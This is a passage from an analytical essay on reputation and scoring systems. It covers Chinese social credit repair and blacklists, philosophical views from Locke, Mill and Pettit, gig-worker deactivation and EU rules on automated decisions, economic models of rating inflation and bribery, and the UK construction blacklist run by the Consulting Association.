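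To have a record removed early, a company has to correct what it did, meet all its obligations, such as paying the fine, and publicly promise that its documents are genuine. It applies for free through Credit China, which passes the request to the agency that made the record and should normally reply within 10 working days. CMS notes that complex cases can take 10 more. A company that submits false documents gets a new record for three years and cannot apply to remove the old one during that time.

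These rules work better for guilty companies than for innocent ones. Suppose two firms each receive a middle-grade fine on 1 April. One broke the rules, pays at once, applies for repair on 1 July when the three months are up, and is off the site by mid-July. The other did nothing wrong and challenges the fine in court. Its record stays up during the case unless the court or reviewing body suspends the penalty, and it can't apply for repair without paying. If the case lasts until November, the innocent firm's record will have stayed up about four months longer than the guilty firm's. Many firms in its position would do better to pay and promise to improve.

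Simple mistakes in publication can be corrected through a faster process. If Credit China shows the wrong details or leaves a record up too long, the company can object, and the site has to pass the objection to the agency within one working day. The agency then has seven working days to check it, or longer in complicated cases. The measures also require private credit firms that take data from Credit China to keep their copies up to date, and those that don't can lose access.

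The central bank's credit reports are a separate record, and its one-off repair policy hid genuine late payments instead of correcting errors. According to the People's Bank of China's *Q&As on the Notice of the People’s Bank of China on Arrangements*, the bank would hide a late payment if the amount was no more than 10,000 yuan, the record dated from 2020 to 2025, and the borrower had paid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply, but they could report an eligible record that still appeared after the deadline. Under the notice, the bank's credit centre then had 30 days to deal with it.

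Yicai's *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults* described the reset as the first major one since the system began in 2006. The system holds data on 1.16 billion people, and the central bank did not estimate how many would benefit. The newswire gmt8press reported in April 2026 that the bank's Beijing branch had later counted more than a million cases of relief in the capital, which gave people back over 10 billion yuan of credit. That is about 10,000 yuan a case.

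The limit applied to each overdue amount separately. Someone with five late debts of 9,000 yuan could clear all of them, while someone with a single late debt of 11,000 had to wait five years after settling it. Lenders also lost some accurate information about who pays on time. The bank accepted this loss to help people hurt by the pandemic, whom it could not easily tell apart from careless borrowers.

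The courts' list of people who have not obeyed judgments is shrinking. In 2025 courts added 2.34 million entries and cleared 2.67 million through credit repair, according to an October 2026 commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*. The courts now try to distinguish debtors who refuse to pay from those who can't. Hayek would have expected a central list to miss that difference. The commentary also warned that swindlers were using the central bank's policy to sell fake repairs, though official repair is free.

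Minor blemishes are very common in China's tax records. Tax authorities had rated 54.67 million businesses by June 2026, and 18.15 million businesses had repaired their records so far that year, according to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026). Only 3.88 million of those, about one in five, got a better rating as a result. If a third of all rated businesses have something to repair in half a year, an entry in these records is weak evidence that a business is dishonest.

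### Why public shaming is hard to undo

Removing a record works best if few people have seen it, but some Chinese agencies publicise offenders' names so that the public will put pressure on them. The legal researchers von Blomberg and Yu describe agencies putting names on billboards, on television, in announcements at local festivities and even in the ringtones callers hear. They found that those named, mostly companies, had nearly always broken a law or disobeyed a court, so the facts were usually not in dispute. But the agencies also call them "untrustworthy", which makes a firm that broke one building regulation look dishonest in general, and readers cannot tell how serious the offence was.

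Once an agency publishes a name, it no longer controls the punishment, because other people carry it out. A court can cancel a fine and have the money returned, but if it cancels a public shaming, the agency takes down its own notice while news sites keep their copies and customers remember. Chinese law allows courts to order apologies and compensation in cases against government agencies, yet von Blomberg and Yu found no court that had done so over a social credit record.

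Many cases fail before they reach that stage. A construction bureau in Jiangsu blacklisted a company for not paying migrant workers, and a different agency then restricted the company from bidding for public contracts. When the company sued the bureau, the court said it should have sued the other agency. In other cases, courts have told plaintiffs to sue whoever runs the blacklist. Courts also regularly deny that publication is a punishment, which matters because an agency that imposes a punishment must warn the target and hear its defence.

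An agency listed Tianheng, a construction management firm in Hangzhou, for 24 months for submitting forged documents. The listing in effect ended the firm's business, but courts at three levels held that the agency had merely published its decision, as it was obliged to do. Lianfa, another construction firm, won at first when a court found that the agency had no legal basis for the penalty, but it lost on appeal. Plaintiffs have done better when an agency skipped a step in the procedure. A court in Deyang ordered an agency to delete a record because it had not told the target beforehand or heard its side.

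Von Blomberg and Yu conclude that only a chance to object before publication protects people effectively, though they found no good way to make agencies respect it if courts will not. Some newer rules provide for a hearing. According to *Economic Daily*, China's financial regulator has had to respect the right of parties it lists as seriously untrustworthy to be informed and to defend themselves since October 2026. In the town with 20 landlords, the equivalent would be to write to each of the 83 people before adding them to the register. That would take 83 letters and some time, and a few bad tenants would find homes in the meantime.

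For names already published, von Blomberg and Yu point to a practice in some Chinese repair programmes, where officials keep the original record and add another explaining why they repaired it. This kind of correction worked best in the warehouse experiment, since it gives readers another account to replace the old one. The national measures of 2026 instead remove repaired records from view. Removal is better for a firm whose offence few people noticed. A firm that was in the newspapers may be better off with the explanation, because the old articles will still turn up in searches and the firm can answer them with an official document.

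## Who answers for a judgement

A tenant who gets a false entry removed from a register can rent again, but she has still lost the money she spent on hotels in the meantime. To hold somebody responsible, she has to find out who judged her, get them to explain why, and make them pay if they were wrong. She may manage only some of these. If a former landlady tells her "You broke my boiler", she knows who judged her and why, but the landlady will probably never pay for being mistaken. Chinese agencies publish blacklists under their own names and usually cite an offence, but they too seem never to pay for a mistake.

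Someone with a bad interpersonal reputation often can't find out who is responsible for it, get an explanation or get compensation. Suppose all 20 landlords in a town refuse a tenant because they have heard that she wrecked a flat. She can't tell who started the story. A private landlord usually doesn't have to explain a refusal, though in many countries he may not refuse her because of her race, for example. If she asks for compensation, each landlord can truthfully say that he was free to choose his tenants and that she would have found a home if any of the other 19 had accepted her.

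If the landlords use a register, its operator holds the entry, knows which landlord supplied it and can probably afford to compensate the tenant. It could meet all her demands, but it has reasons to refuse. Landlords may stop reporting bad tenants if the register identifies them as the source, and tenants who know exactly how a score works may learn to cheat it. Some secrecy may therefore help keep the register accurate. The operator also has a purely selfish reason for silence, because every mistake it admits may lead to a claim.

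Where no special law applies, her position is roughly this:

| Who judges | Can she find out who it was? | Do they have to give reasons? | Can she make them pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours who gossip | Seldom | No | Only by suing for defamation |
| Landlords who decide separately | Yes | Usually not | Hardly ever |
| A register | The operator, but perhaps not its informant | Only if its own rules say so | Seldom |
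| An app that removes drivers with low customer ratings | The firm, but not the customers | Only if its own rules say so | Seldom |

### Locke and Mill on the power of opinion

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke wrote that people judge their actions by God's law, the state's law and the "law of opinion or reputation". Under the law of opinion, each society or club praises what it calls virtue and blames what it calls vice. Locke says that when people form a state, they give up the use of force against their fellow citizens but keep the power to think well or ill of them.

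Locke expected readers to object that private people cannot make a law, because they have no power to enforce it. He replied that opinion is the hardest of the three laws to escape. Sinners put off thinking about God's punishment or expect to make their peace with him, and criminals hope that nobody will catch them. But the company a man keeps always dislikes him for going against its opinions, and Locke thought that not one person in ten thousand could bear the constant condemnation of "his own club".

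This is too strong, since cheats often hide what they do. Frank Ellis also ignored both the ranchette owners and the Cattlemen's Association in Shasta County, so either he was one of Locke's rare exceptions or he regarded neither group as his club. Locke also held that opinion settles only what people call virtue, and that God's law is the true standard. A man whose neighbours condemn him may therefore be in the right, but everyone he could appeal to has already taken part in the judgement.

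The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society can tyrannize people without help from officials. Its penalties are usually milder than the state's, but it "leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. He concluded that people need protection from prevailing opinion as well as from the government.

Mill protects people by limiting what society may punish. If a man's conduct concerns only himself, Mill says, others may advise him, try to persuade him or avoid him, but no more. If it harms other people, society may punish him by law or by social pressure. Neighbours may therefore punish a trader who cheats or a tenant who wrecks a flat, but not a tenant who drinks too much at home and always pays her rent.

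Avoiding someone can hurt him as much as punishing him, so the distinction between the two needs some defence. Mill says people may avoid a man whose private habits they dislike and warn others about him, but may not "parade the avoidance". The man may suffer severely as a side effect of others choosing their own company, but they may not set out to hurt him.

Some critics see no real difference between avoiding someone and punishing him, and the historian Joseph Hamburger treated the avoidance Mill allowed as punishment. In *Mill's On Liberty and Social Pressure* (*Utilitas*, 2020), T. M. Wilkinson argues that Mill's distinction is coherent and marks a real difference. He concedes that it may be hard to apply, because an observer often can't tell whether someone is avoiding a man for her own sake or to punish him. He also accepts that Mill's principle leaves a good deal of social pressure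 in place, but argues that Mill had other ways of dealing with it.

Mill's line between avoiding a man and punishing him is easier to apply to a scorer. When an agency puts a man on a no-fly list, neither the agency nor the airline, which has to obey, is choosing its own company. The list is meant to put him at a disadvantage or keep him off aircraft, so the agency cannot defend it as mere avoidance, even if a court agrees that publishing a name is no punishment. A register that gives landlords information and leaves them free to decide is closer to the warnings that Mill allowed.

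### Who may punish a neighbour

Mill's principle allows society to punish harmful conduct, but it doesn't settle who in society may do the punishing. The American philosopher Linda Radzik addresses this question in *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020), which covers telling people off, boycotting businesses and shaming wrongdoers online. She argues that such punishment should aim to press wrongdoers to make amends, and that people need some authority to apply that pressure, even when the wrongdoer deserves it. In earlier work she argued that people don't have to answer to everyone for everything they do. A friend's broken promise, for instance, may be none of a stranger's business.

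Radzik concluded in a 2016 article that gossip is most likely to be permissible when it least resembles punishment. Telling a landlord that a prospective tenant wrecked the last flat they rented is a warning the landlord needs, while telling the tenant's hairdresser is more like a penalty.

If the aim is amends, the pressure ought to stop once the wrongdoer has made them. One neighbour can stop shunning him, but nobody can make a whole town stop, and people who heard the story late may start after he has paid for the damage. Institutional scoring has an advantage here, because an institution can end its own sanction on a fixed day, as Chinese agencies do under the credit repair rules. But an institution often has a weaker claim to authority. A lender has a grievance against a borrower who failed to repay, while the credit bureau that lowers his score has only a contract with the lender.

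### Can a crowd dominate?

Mill worried about what society does to people, whereas political philosophers in the republican tradition worry about what others could do to them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone is dominated when another person has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's continuing kindness.

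A scorer that can remove anyone it likes would therefore dominate the people it scores even if it never made a mistake. For *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch asked 127 people in Texas who drove, shopped or delivered for apps whether they feared deactivation, which is when a firm locks a worker out of its app. Sixty-five were fearful or very fearful, but only 40 had been deactivated, so at least 25 feared a power that had never been used on them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes interviews across a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

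Pettit thinks a state needs some such power, but he wants the people subject to it to control it through laws, courts and chances to contest decisions. On this view, a right to reasons and a right of appeal correct mistakes and also stop the scorer from doing as it pleases to people whose records are accurate.

Philosophers disagree about whether opinion that nobody controls can dominate anyone. Pettit says that only an agent can dominate, meaning a person or a group that acts as one, and not a system or network. Twenty landlords who separately dislike a woman may leave her homeless, but none of them has her in his power. If they set up a register and one man decides whose name goes on it, she is in his power because he can bar her from every flat in town, but he is also the first person she can hold responsible.

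Alan Coffee argued in 2015, drawing on the eighteenth-century writer Mary Wollstonecraft, that customs and prejudices can dominate people even under fair laws. A woman who contested her treatment in Wollstonecraft's day had to persuade people whose ideas about women made them discount what she said. Dorothea Gädeke argued in 2020 that one person's power over another usually depends on how everyone else would be likely to act. On this view, a husband can dominate his wife partly because neighbours and employers would take his side.

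The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in 2017. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, then any group that could join forces against a person dominates him. Such a group always exists, so nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. Pettit's requirement that only agents can dominate excludes most of these merely possible groups, but it also excludes the prejudiced town.

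The case for calling the town a dominator is strongest when its opinions are predictable. If every landlord distrusts women who live alone, a single woman has to dress, entertain and explain herself with all of them in mind, much as a servant watches a master's moods. But unlike a master, the town can't single her out on a whim, and no court can order it to stop. Laws that forbid refusing tenants on particular grounds can help her, and so can landlords from elsewhere. Gädeke's point helps to identify a master in a crowd that seems to have none. If everyone in town takes their opinions from the same landowner, he can ruin anybody by speaking against them, though he holds no office and keeps no list.

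In the symposium *A Dystopian Future?*, edited by Orgad and Reijers (2019), Wessel Reijers argues that scoring people as citizens amounts to rule by a master. He compares the ruler to a craftsman, who controls both his materials and what he makes of them. A factory controls its workers only at work, but citizenship covers all of public life. Reijers finds a score much less troubling if it covers only one activity, such as driving.

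Jens van 't Klooster replied in the same symposium that people in the West seldom apply such strict tests to their own markets, which he considers no more just. He would look less at the scoring technology than at the political institutions that govern it. A market can also keep a person off a plane if she can't afford the ticket, but the ticket price doesn't depend on what she said about the airline last week, while an official score could.

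Burgess and Wysel (2022), in *China's Social Credit System*, accept that almost everyone lives with informal feedback that rewards good behaviour and punishes bad. But they see a serious danger to freedom of opinion and expression in China's plans, because the Communist Party both controls the feedback and contributes to it. Someone who falls out with one neighbour can complain to another, but a critic of the Party would be scored by the Party itself.

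### Drivers and couriers removed by an app

Platform work is a good test of institutional scoring because the firms keep detailed records and could easily explain their decisions. Of the 40 deactivated workers in the Texas survey, nearly half said the company had later cleared them. A third got no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal. The figures show that some people lost their work by mistake and struggled to find out why, but not how often the firms make mistakes in general, because Human Rights Watch did not use a representative sample and relied on the workers' own accounts.

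A worker can also win an appeal and still be worse off. In November 2020 the delivery firm Favor deactivated a woman identified in the report as Lucy M., alleging that she had not completed a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to prove that she had, and Favor reinstated her a week later. The job was her only source of income, and by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

Sandra C., a shopper for the delivery firm Shipt, got a warning that more than 10 percent of her deliveries had been late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60 that month. She took the firm's online punctuality course because she thought it would be easier than appealing, much as an innocent Chinese company may find it easier to pay a fine. Shipt then deactivated her for not taking the course, and she had to take it twice more before the firm let her back.

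Customer ratings create a further problem, because anonymous customers make the judgements and a powerful firm uses them. Wilson and De Paoli (2019), in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems*, point out that users of such systems can judge people in public, often without giving them a chance to explain themselves. A Shipt shopper called Jacob F. got four stars from a customer who had not answered his questions about replacing items that were out of stock. He needed about a month of five-star orders to get the rating out of his average. The customer may have meant four stars as praise, and the firm could say that it only counted what customers told it, so neither really answered for the loss.

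In most of the United States, what a deactivated worker can demand depends on the firms' own rules. Seattle is an exception. Its ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, generally requires delivery firms and similar platforms to give 14 days' notice, hand over the records behind the decision and have a person review any challenge. It also bars them from removing someone solely because of an average customer rating. Uber and Instacart argued that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech, but a federal appeals court refused to block it in July 2025. Human Rights Watch's *New bill could curb exploitation of US gig workers* (2025) describes a Senate bill, introduced in July 2025, that would make platforms disclose how they use algorithms to suspend workers.

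In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery firm Deliveroo over a scoring system that gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The court in effect told the firm to take the reason for an absence into account.

In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers. Another court later imposed €584,000 in penalties because Uber had not complied, so even a court order may not get drivers an explanation quickly.

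### Automated decisions in EU law

The Amsterdam case depended on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are some exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the firm must then normally let them ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

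When a lender relies on a credit score, it can be unclear who made the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but it treated the details as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision. The lender could hardly explain a score it had bought, so the applicant could not get reasons from either firm.

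In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore has to meet the conditions of Article 22 itself. The ruling did not ban credit scores, and left the German court to decide whether German law allowed an exception for them. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people can check for themselves.

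In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month. The refusal followed an automated credit check by a local company in the Dun & Bradstreet group. The court held that a person in this position is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the firm actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough. The firm might instead tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different, for example if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

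Both rulings protect people only from decisions that are wholly or almost wholly automatic. A lender can avoid Article 22 by having a clerk weigh the score against other evidence, which helps the applicant if the clerk has the time and the power to disagree. The protection may also shrink, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could use a fully automated decision to make a contract even where a human could have decided.

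The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported that it was the second-largest fine ever under EU privacy law. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, and Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Uber has appealed. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that it had dropped these policies years ago and that drivers now get human review and a chance to appeal.

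The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. A driver whom Uber removed in 2018 waited eight years for the regulator's finding. A regulator's fine can make a firm change its practices, but this one goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closer to giving workers all three things that the tenant needed. A human must make any decision to suspend or remove a worker, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation for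 the damage if that is no longer possible. These rules cover self-employed workers as well as employees. Under them, Favor would have had to give Lucy M. its reasons by the day its decision took effect.

Customers can stay anonymous under the directive, so a worker with low ratings may still not know who gave them. But the firm has to explain and defend how it used the ratings, which matters more because the firm is the one that takes away the work.

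EU countries had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), and unions warned that some governments planned to weaken existing labour law. The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by 1 December.

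The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private firm until her country has passed a law to implement it. In the other 23 countries she can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, but it sets no two-week deadline for reviewing a removal. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay over a directive that protects whistleblowers.

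*A window of opportunity at risk*, an article in Internet Policy Review, finds that German debate about the directive has also narrowed, to whether platform workers are legally employees. That question affects their pay and insurance, but a self-employed courier needs reasons for her removal from a platform just as much as an employee does.

### Competition and exit

Defenders of the platforms can reply that such rules are unnecessary, because a firm that wrongly removes good drivers will lose them to its rivals. Many workers can also choose to leave. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, only 31 percent of current or recent platform workers said the work was their main source of income. Human Rights Watch's *US major companies violate gig workers rights* (2025) quotes a statement from the ride-hailing firm Lyft that app-based work lets people fit jobs around their other commitments.

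Competition pushes a firm to avoid mistakes only as far as they cost it money, and wrongly removing a driver may cost a platform very little. Suppose passengers pay $800 a week for a driver's rides, and he keeps $600 while the platform keeps $200. If the platform wrongly removes him for two weeks, he loses $1,200 before fuel and other costs. If other drivers pick up 95 percent of his passengers, the platform loses 5 percent of its $400 share for those two weeks, or $20.

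Suppose a passenger makes a vague complaint about him, and a serious incident would do $100,000 of harm, all of it paid for by the platform. Suspending him costs the platform only $20, so it saves money by doing so if the chance of an incident is greater than one in 5,000. Counting his loss as well, suspending him is worthwhile only if the chance is greater than about one in 80. Between those two figures, a platform that follows its own interest will suspend drivers whom it would be better to leave at work. Rivals face the same costs, so they have no reason to behave differently. If the platform had to compensate drivers it suspended wrongly, its threshold would rise to about one in 80. Making the scorer pay therefore improves its judgements as well as compensating people.

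Going elsewhere is harder for a worker who depends on one firm. In *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch put Uber's share of the US ride-hailing market at 76 percent and DoorDash's share of food delivery at 67 percent. Nearly four in ten of the Texas workers had bought a vehicle for the work, and they still have to pay for it after a firm removes them. Working for several apps would spread the risk, but the firms' reward schemes discourage it. In a scheme DoorDash was testing, workers got priority for the best-paid orders only if they accepted 70 percent of the orders offered and made 100 deliveries in 30 days.

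A bad mark can also follow a worker to another company. Since 2021 Uber and Lyft have shared information about drivers they removed for the most serious offences, such as sexual assault. This protects passengers from a dangerous driver who would otherwise switch apps. But a driver wrongly accused of such an offence can't start again with the main rival, so he especially needs a fair hearing.

Most people can't leave a credit bureau, because they aren't its customers. A lender who dislikes one bureau's scores can buy from another, but a borrower never signed up with any bureau and can't withdraw her file. Competition for lenders' business gives bureaus a reason to predict defaults well, which helps borrowers whom a cruder score would reject. It gives them much less reason to answer letters from one person whose file is wrong.

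The Platform Work Directive tries to make it easier for workers to leave a platform by giving them the right to take their ratings and reviews to another. This will help a courier with 4.9 stars who is tired of her employer's rules, but a courier removed for low ratings gains nothing by taking them to a rival, whether or not he deserved them.

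## How each system is captured

A reputation system is captured when it comes to serve the people who run it or can influence it instead of the people who rely on it. This can happen without anyone breaking the law. An online marketplace that takes a commission on every sale earns more when buyers trust its sellers, and may earn slightly more still when buyers also trust a few sellers who don't deserve it.

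### A marketplace that flatters its sellers

*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace of this kind. Honest sellers deliver what the buyer has paid for, and cheats deliver nothing. The platform marks an honest seller as good with probability *a* and a cheat as good with probability *f*, called the false-positive rate. On the landlords' register, a false positive meant the opposite, a good tenant with a bad mark.

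In an honest sale, the buyer and seller each gain *r*. In a dishonest one, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. Both kinds of seller pay a commission *c* on each sale. If *r* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.72, an honest seller keeps 0.13 per sale and a cheat keeps 0.28, so cheating is more profitable unless the marks lead buyers to avoid cheats.

Buyers know how common honest sellers are and how reliable the marks are, but not which sellers are honest. When nearly all sellers are honest, buyers will buy even from those with a bad mark. Cheats then earn more than honest sellers, and other sellers copy them. As cheats become common, buyers buy only from sellers with a good mark, which favours honest sellers. The market settles where buyers would break even on average by buying from a badly marked seller, which they do half the time. The share of honest sellers is then (1 − *f*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) +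 1 − *f*).

If the platform gives 90 percent of honest sellers a good mark, the formulas give these results for every 1,000 buyers:

| Cheats marked good (*f*) | Honest sellers | Sales | Sales by cheats | Commission | Buyers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 915 | 39 | 659 | 705 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 916 | 58 | 660 | 672 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 919 | 87 | 662 | 620 |
| Above 0.42 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

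A platform that marks 40 percent of cheats as good, instead of none, raises its income by about half a percent, while buyers lose 12 percent of their gains and cheats make more than twice as many sales. The platform has only a weak motive to do this, but it is careless with other people's money, like the ride-hailing firm that loses $20 by wrongly suspending a driver who loses $1,200.

The platform can't do this indefinitely. An honest seller keeps 0.13 per sale and gets a good mark 90 percent of the time, which is worth 0.117 on average. A cheat keeps 0.28 per sale and gets a good mark a fraction *f* of the time, so he earns the same when *f* is 0.117/0.28, or about 0.42. Above that, cheating earns more even if buyers follow the marks. Honest sellers then disappear, and buyers stop buying.

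If the platform never gave an honest seller a bad mark, it would gain nothing by giving cheats good ones. But accuracy is expensive, and Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also studied a platform that has to pay for it. If it spends nothing, it marks 60 percent of honest sellers and 40 percent of cheats as good. Over a wide range of conditions, its most profitable policy was to spend money to mark more honest sellers and more cheats as good.

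A platform that can set its own commission charges a lot and marks sellers more accurately, which suits buyers better than sellers. The high commission leaves honest sellers with so little that they survive only if the marks clearly favour them. With the same *r* and *a*, the highest workable *f* is 0.65 when the commission is 0.45, but only 0.225 when it is 0.8. In practice, competition from other platforms and ordinary shops limits the commission.

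The model leaves out repeat purchases and rival platforms, and a mark lasts only one round. A buyer who remembers being cheated may abandon the platform, which would cost it far more than half a percent. The model therefore shows that a platform has a reason to flatter sellers, but not that real platforms do.

### Why ratings rise

Ratings on real platforms are flattering. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites studies in which more than 90 percent of eBay sellers had at least 98 percent positive ratings and almost 95 percent of Airbnb hosts averaged 4.5 stars or more. On oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers, average ratings rose by one star in seven years.

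Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that ratings had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the rise, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards. Raters in that marketplace were candid when their ratings were private, but the ratings started to rise once the marketplace began publishing them.

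Filippas and colleagues attribute inflated ratings to raters' wish not to harm the person they are rating. A passenger who knows that a driver could lose his job over a four-star rating gives five for a mediocre ride. As more people do this, four stars becomes a worse mark, and the next passenger has more reason to give five. The penalty that makes drivers care about ratings also makes the ratings less informative.

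This explanation doesn't require the platform to distort anything, but the platform decides whether to publish ratings and what penalty to attach to them. It can also choose a better scale. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a field test in an online labour market where clients rated freelancers with phrases instead of numbers, the top ones being like "the best I have ever hired". Ratings on these scales did not noticeably rise in 90 days, whereas the average in another system rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in its first three months. However, the test was short, since ratings usually inflate over years, and clients who gave many ratings did become more generous.

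Platforms that know about such scales but keep five stars may be content with flattering ratings, as Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model would predict, or may just be keeping what users are used to. eBay's 2003 display change is some evidence against the first explanation, since it made negative ratings matter more.

### What it takes to bribe a judge

A scorer that earns no commission can still take bribes from the people it judges. Kessinger and Plotkin used a model of a public judge to show how a shared verdict sustains cooperation. They also asked how often someone would have to check the judge for bribes.

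Suppose 1,000 people can do one another favours that cost the helper 1 and give the recipient 5. If the judge errs 5 percent of the time, an honest person gains 3.8 a round on average. Everyone pays a tenth of that, 0.38, towards the judge's salary of 380. An auditor occasionally checks the judge and dismisses him if he has taken a bribe.

If the auditor checks the judge in 1 percent of rounds, taking a bribe costs the judge an average of 1 percent of his salary, or 3.8, so he will accept any bribe above that. A cheat who pays about 3.8 always has a good name and receives 5 from the others, which leaves him 1.2. An honest taxpayer keeps 3.42 and has no reason to copy him. If the auditor checks only once in 1,000 rounds, the bribe falls to 0.38, the cheat keeps 4.62, and bribery spreads. Cheats and honest taxpayers do equally well at one audit in about 240 rounds.

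An auditor has to check a badly paid judge much more often. If people pay the judge only 1 percent of their gains instead of 10 percent, he earns 38 and has less to lose, so the auditor has to check him about once in 31 rounds.

Adding judges does not make bribery more expensive if they share the same budget. Two judges paid 190 each will each accept half the bribe that one judge paid 380 would, so bribing both costs the same as bribing the one. If a single approval is enough for a good reputation, the cheat needs to bribe only one of the two, which halves the cost. The tolerant pair of judges that almost eliminates undeserved bad marks is therefore also the cheapest to corrupt. Kessinger and Plotkin consider only one briber at a time, which may make bribery look more expensive than it is. Ten cheats could split the cost, because together they need to compensate the judge for losing his job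 only once.

Watching the public more closely can make things worse. Some cheats in the model don't pay the tax, and they bribe the judge only if the authorities catch them. With the figures above, if the auditor checks the judge in fewer than about 1.2 percent of rounds, catching these cheats more often makes them better off. They refuse to help anyone, so they would usually have a bad reputation, but each time they are caught they bribe the judge to give them a good one.

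Everyday judgement also affects how easily a central judge can become corrupt. People in groups that already keep good order through gossip gain less from a central judge, so they will pay less for one, and Kessinger and Plotkin conclude that this makes the judge more open to bribery. A country of close-knit groups that sets up a national register may need to spend more on it than its citizens think it is worth.

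### The Consulting Association

From 1993 to 2009, the Consulting Association kept secret files on about 3,200 people for Britain's big building companies. *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), a report by Parliament's Scottish Affairs Committee, describes how it worked. The association's chief officer, Ian Kerr, had spent 24 years at the Economic League, which was set up just after the First World War to fight subversion and defend free enterprise. One of the companies, Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd, lent the association £10,000 to buy the files that a group of construction firms had built up within the League.

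Forty-three companies or company divisions subscribed at some point. They paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus £1 to £2.20 for each name they checked. A clerk faxed Kerr a list of applicants, and he telephoned back to say "All clear" or to name an exception. He gave the details of an exception only to one senior contact at the company. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks. Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices* reported that firms paid Kerr's business £478,937 in its last three years.

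The files show that the companies wanted to avoid strikes and delays. One card described a good worker who had "proved to be very militant". Others recorded that a man had raised safety problems with the site manager or had organised a petition about homelessness. The only reason given on one card was that the man was somebody's son. The MPs thought many entries were "little more than gossip".

Some of this gossip came from union officials. Several cards recorded that the electricians' union had said no to a man, and another recorded a union's complaint about a member's conduct in its internal affairs. An official could probably have used the file to keep a rival out of work, although the companies had set it up to protect themselves from unions.

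People who knew a worker could sometimes overcome a bad entry in the file. In 2005 a man asked a friend who was a project manager why a company had turned him down. The manager said the man had worked there for six years through subcontractors and was one of the best workers, and the company decided only to keep an eye on him. Most applicants had no such friend and did not know the file existed.

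Alan Wainwright, a manager at a subsidiary of Balfour Beatty, complained to his head office in 2005 that it was blacklisting workers. He told the MPs that he was then blacklisted himself and could not get work. The association was still running three years later, when an article in *The Guardian* led the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, to trace it to an office in Droitwich. In February 2009 investigators searched the office and seized the workers' files, but left at least 90 percent of the papers behind. Files on environmental activists were among the papers that did not survive.

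Redress came slowly. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which McAlpine paid. The ICO invited people who thought they might be on the list to call, and 2,400 did, but by 2013 it had matched only 198 of them to a file. Balfour Beatty told the MPs that it had not sacked anyone over the matter. Dave Smith, a construction worker, took the building firm Carillion to an employment tribunal, and Carillion accepted that he had been on the blacklist. He still lost because he had worked for a subcontractor, not Carillion itself.

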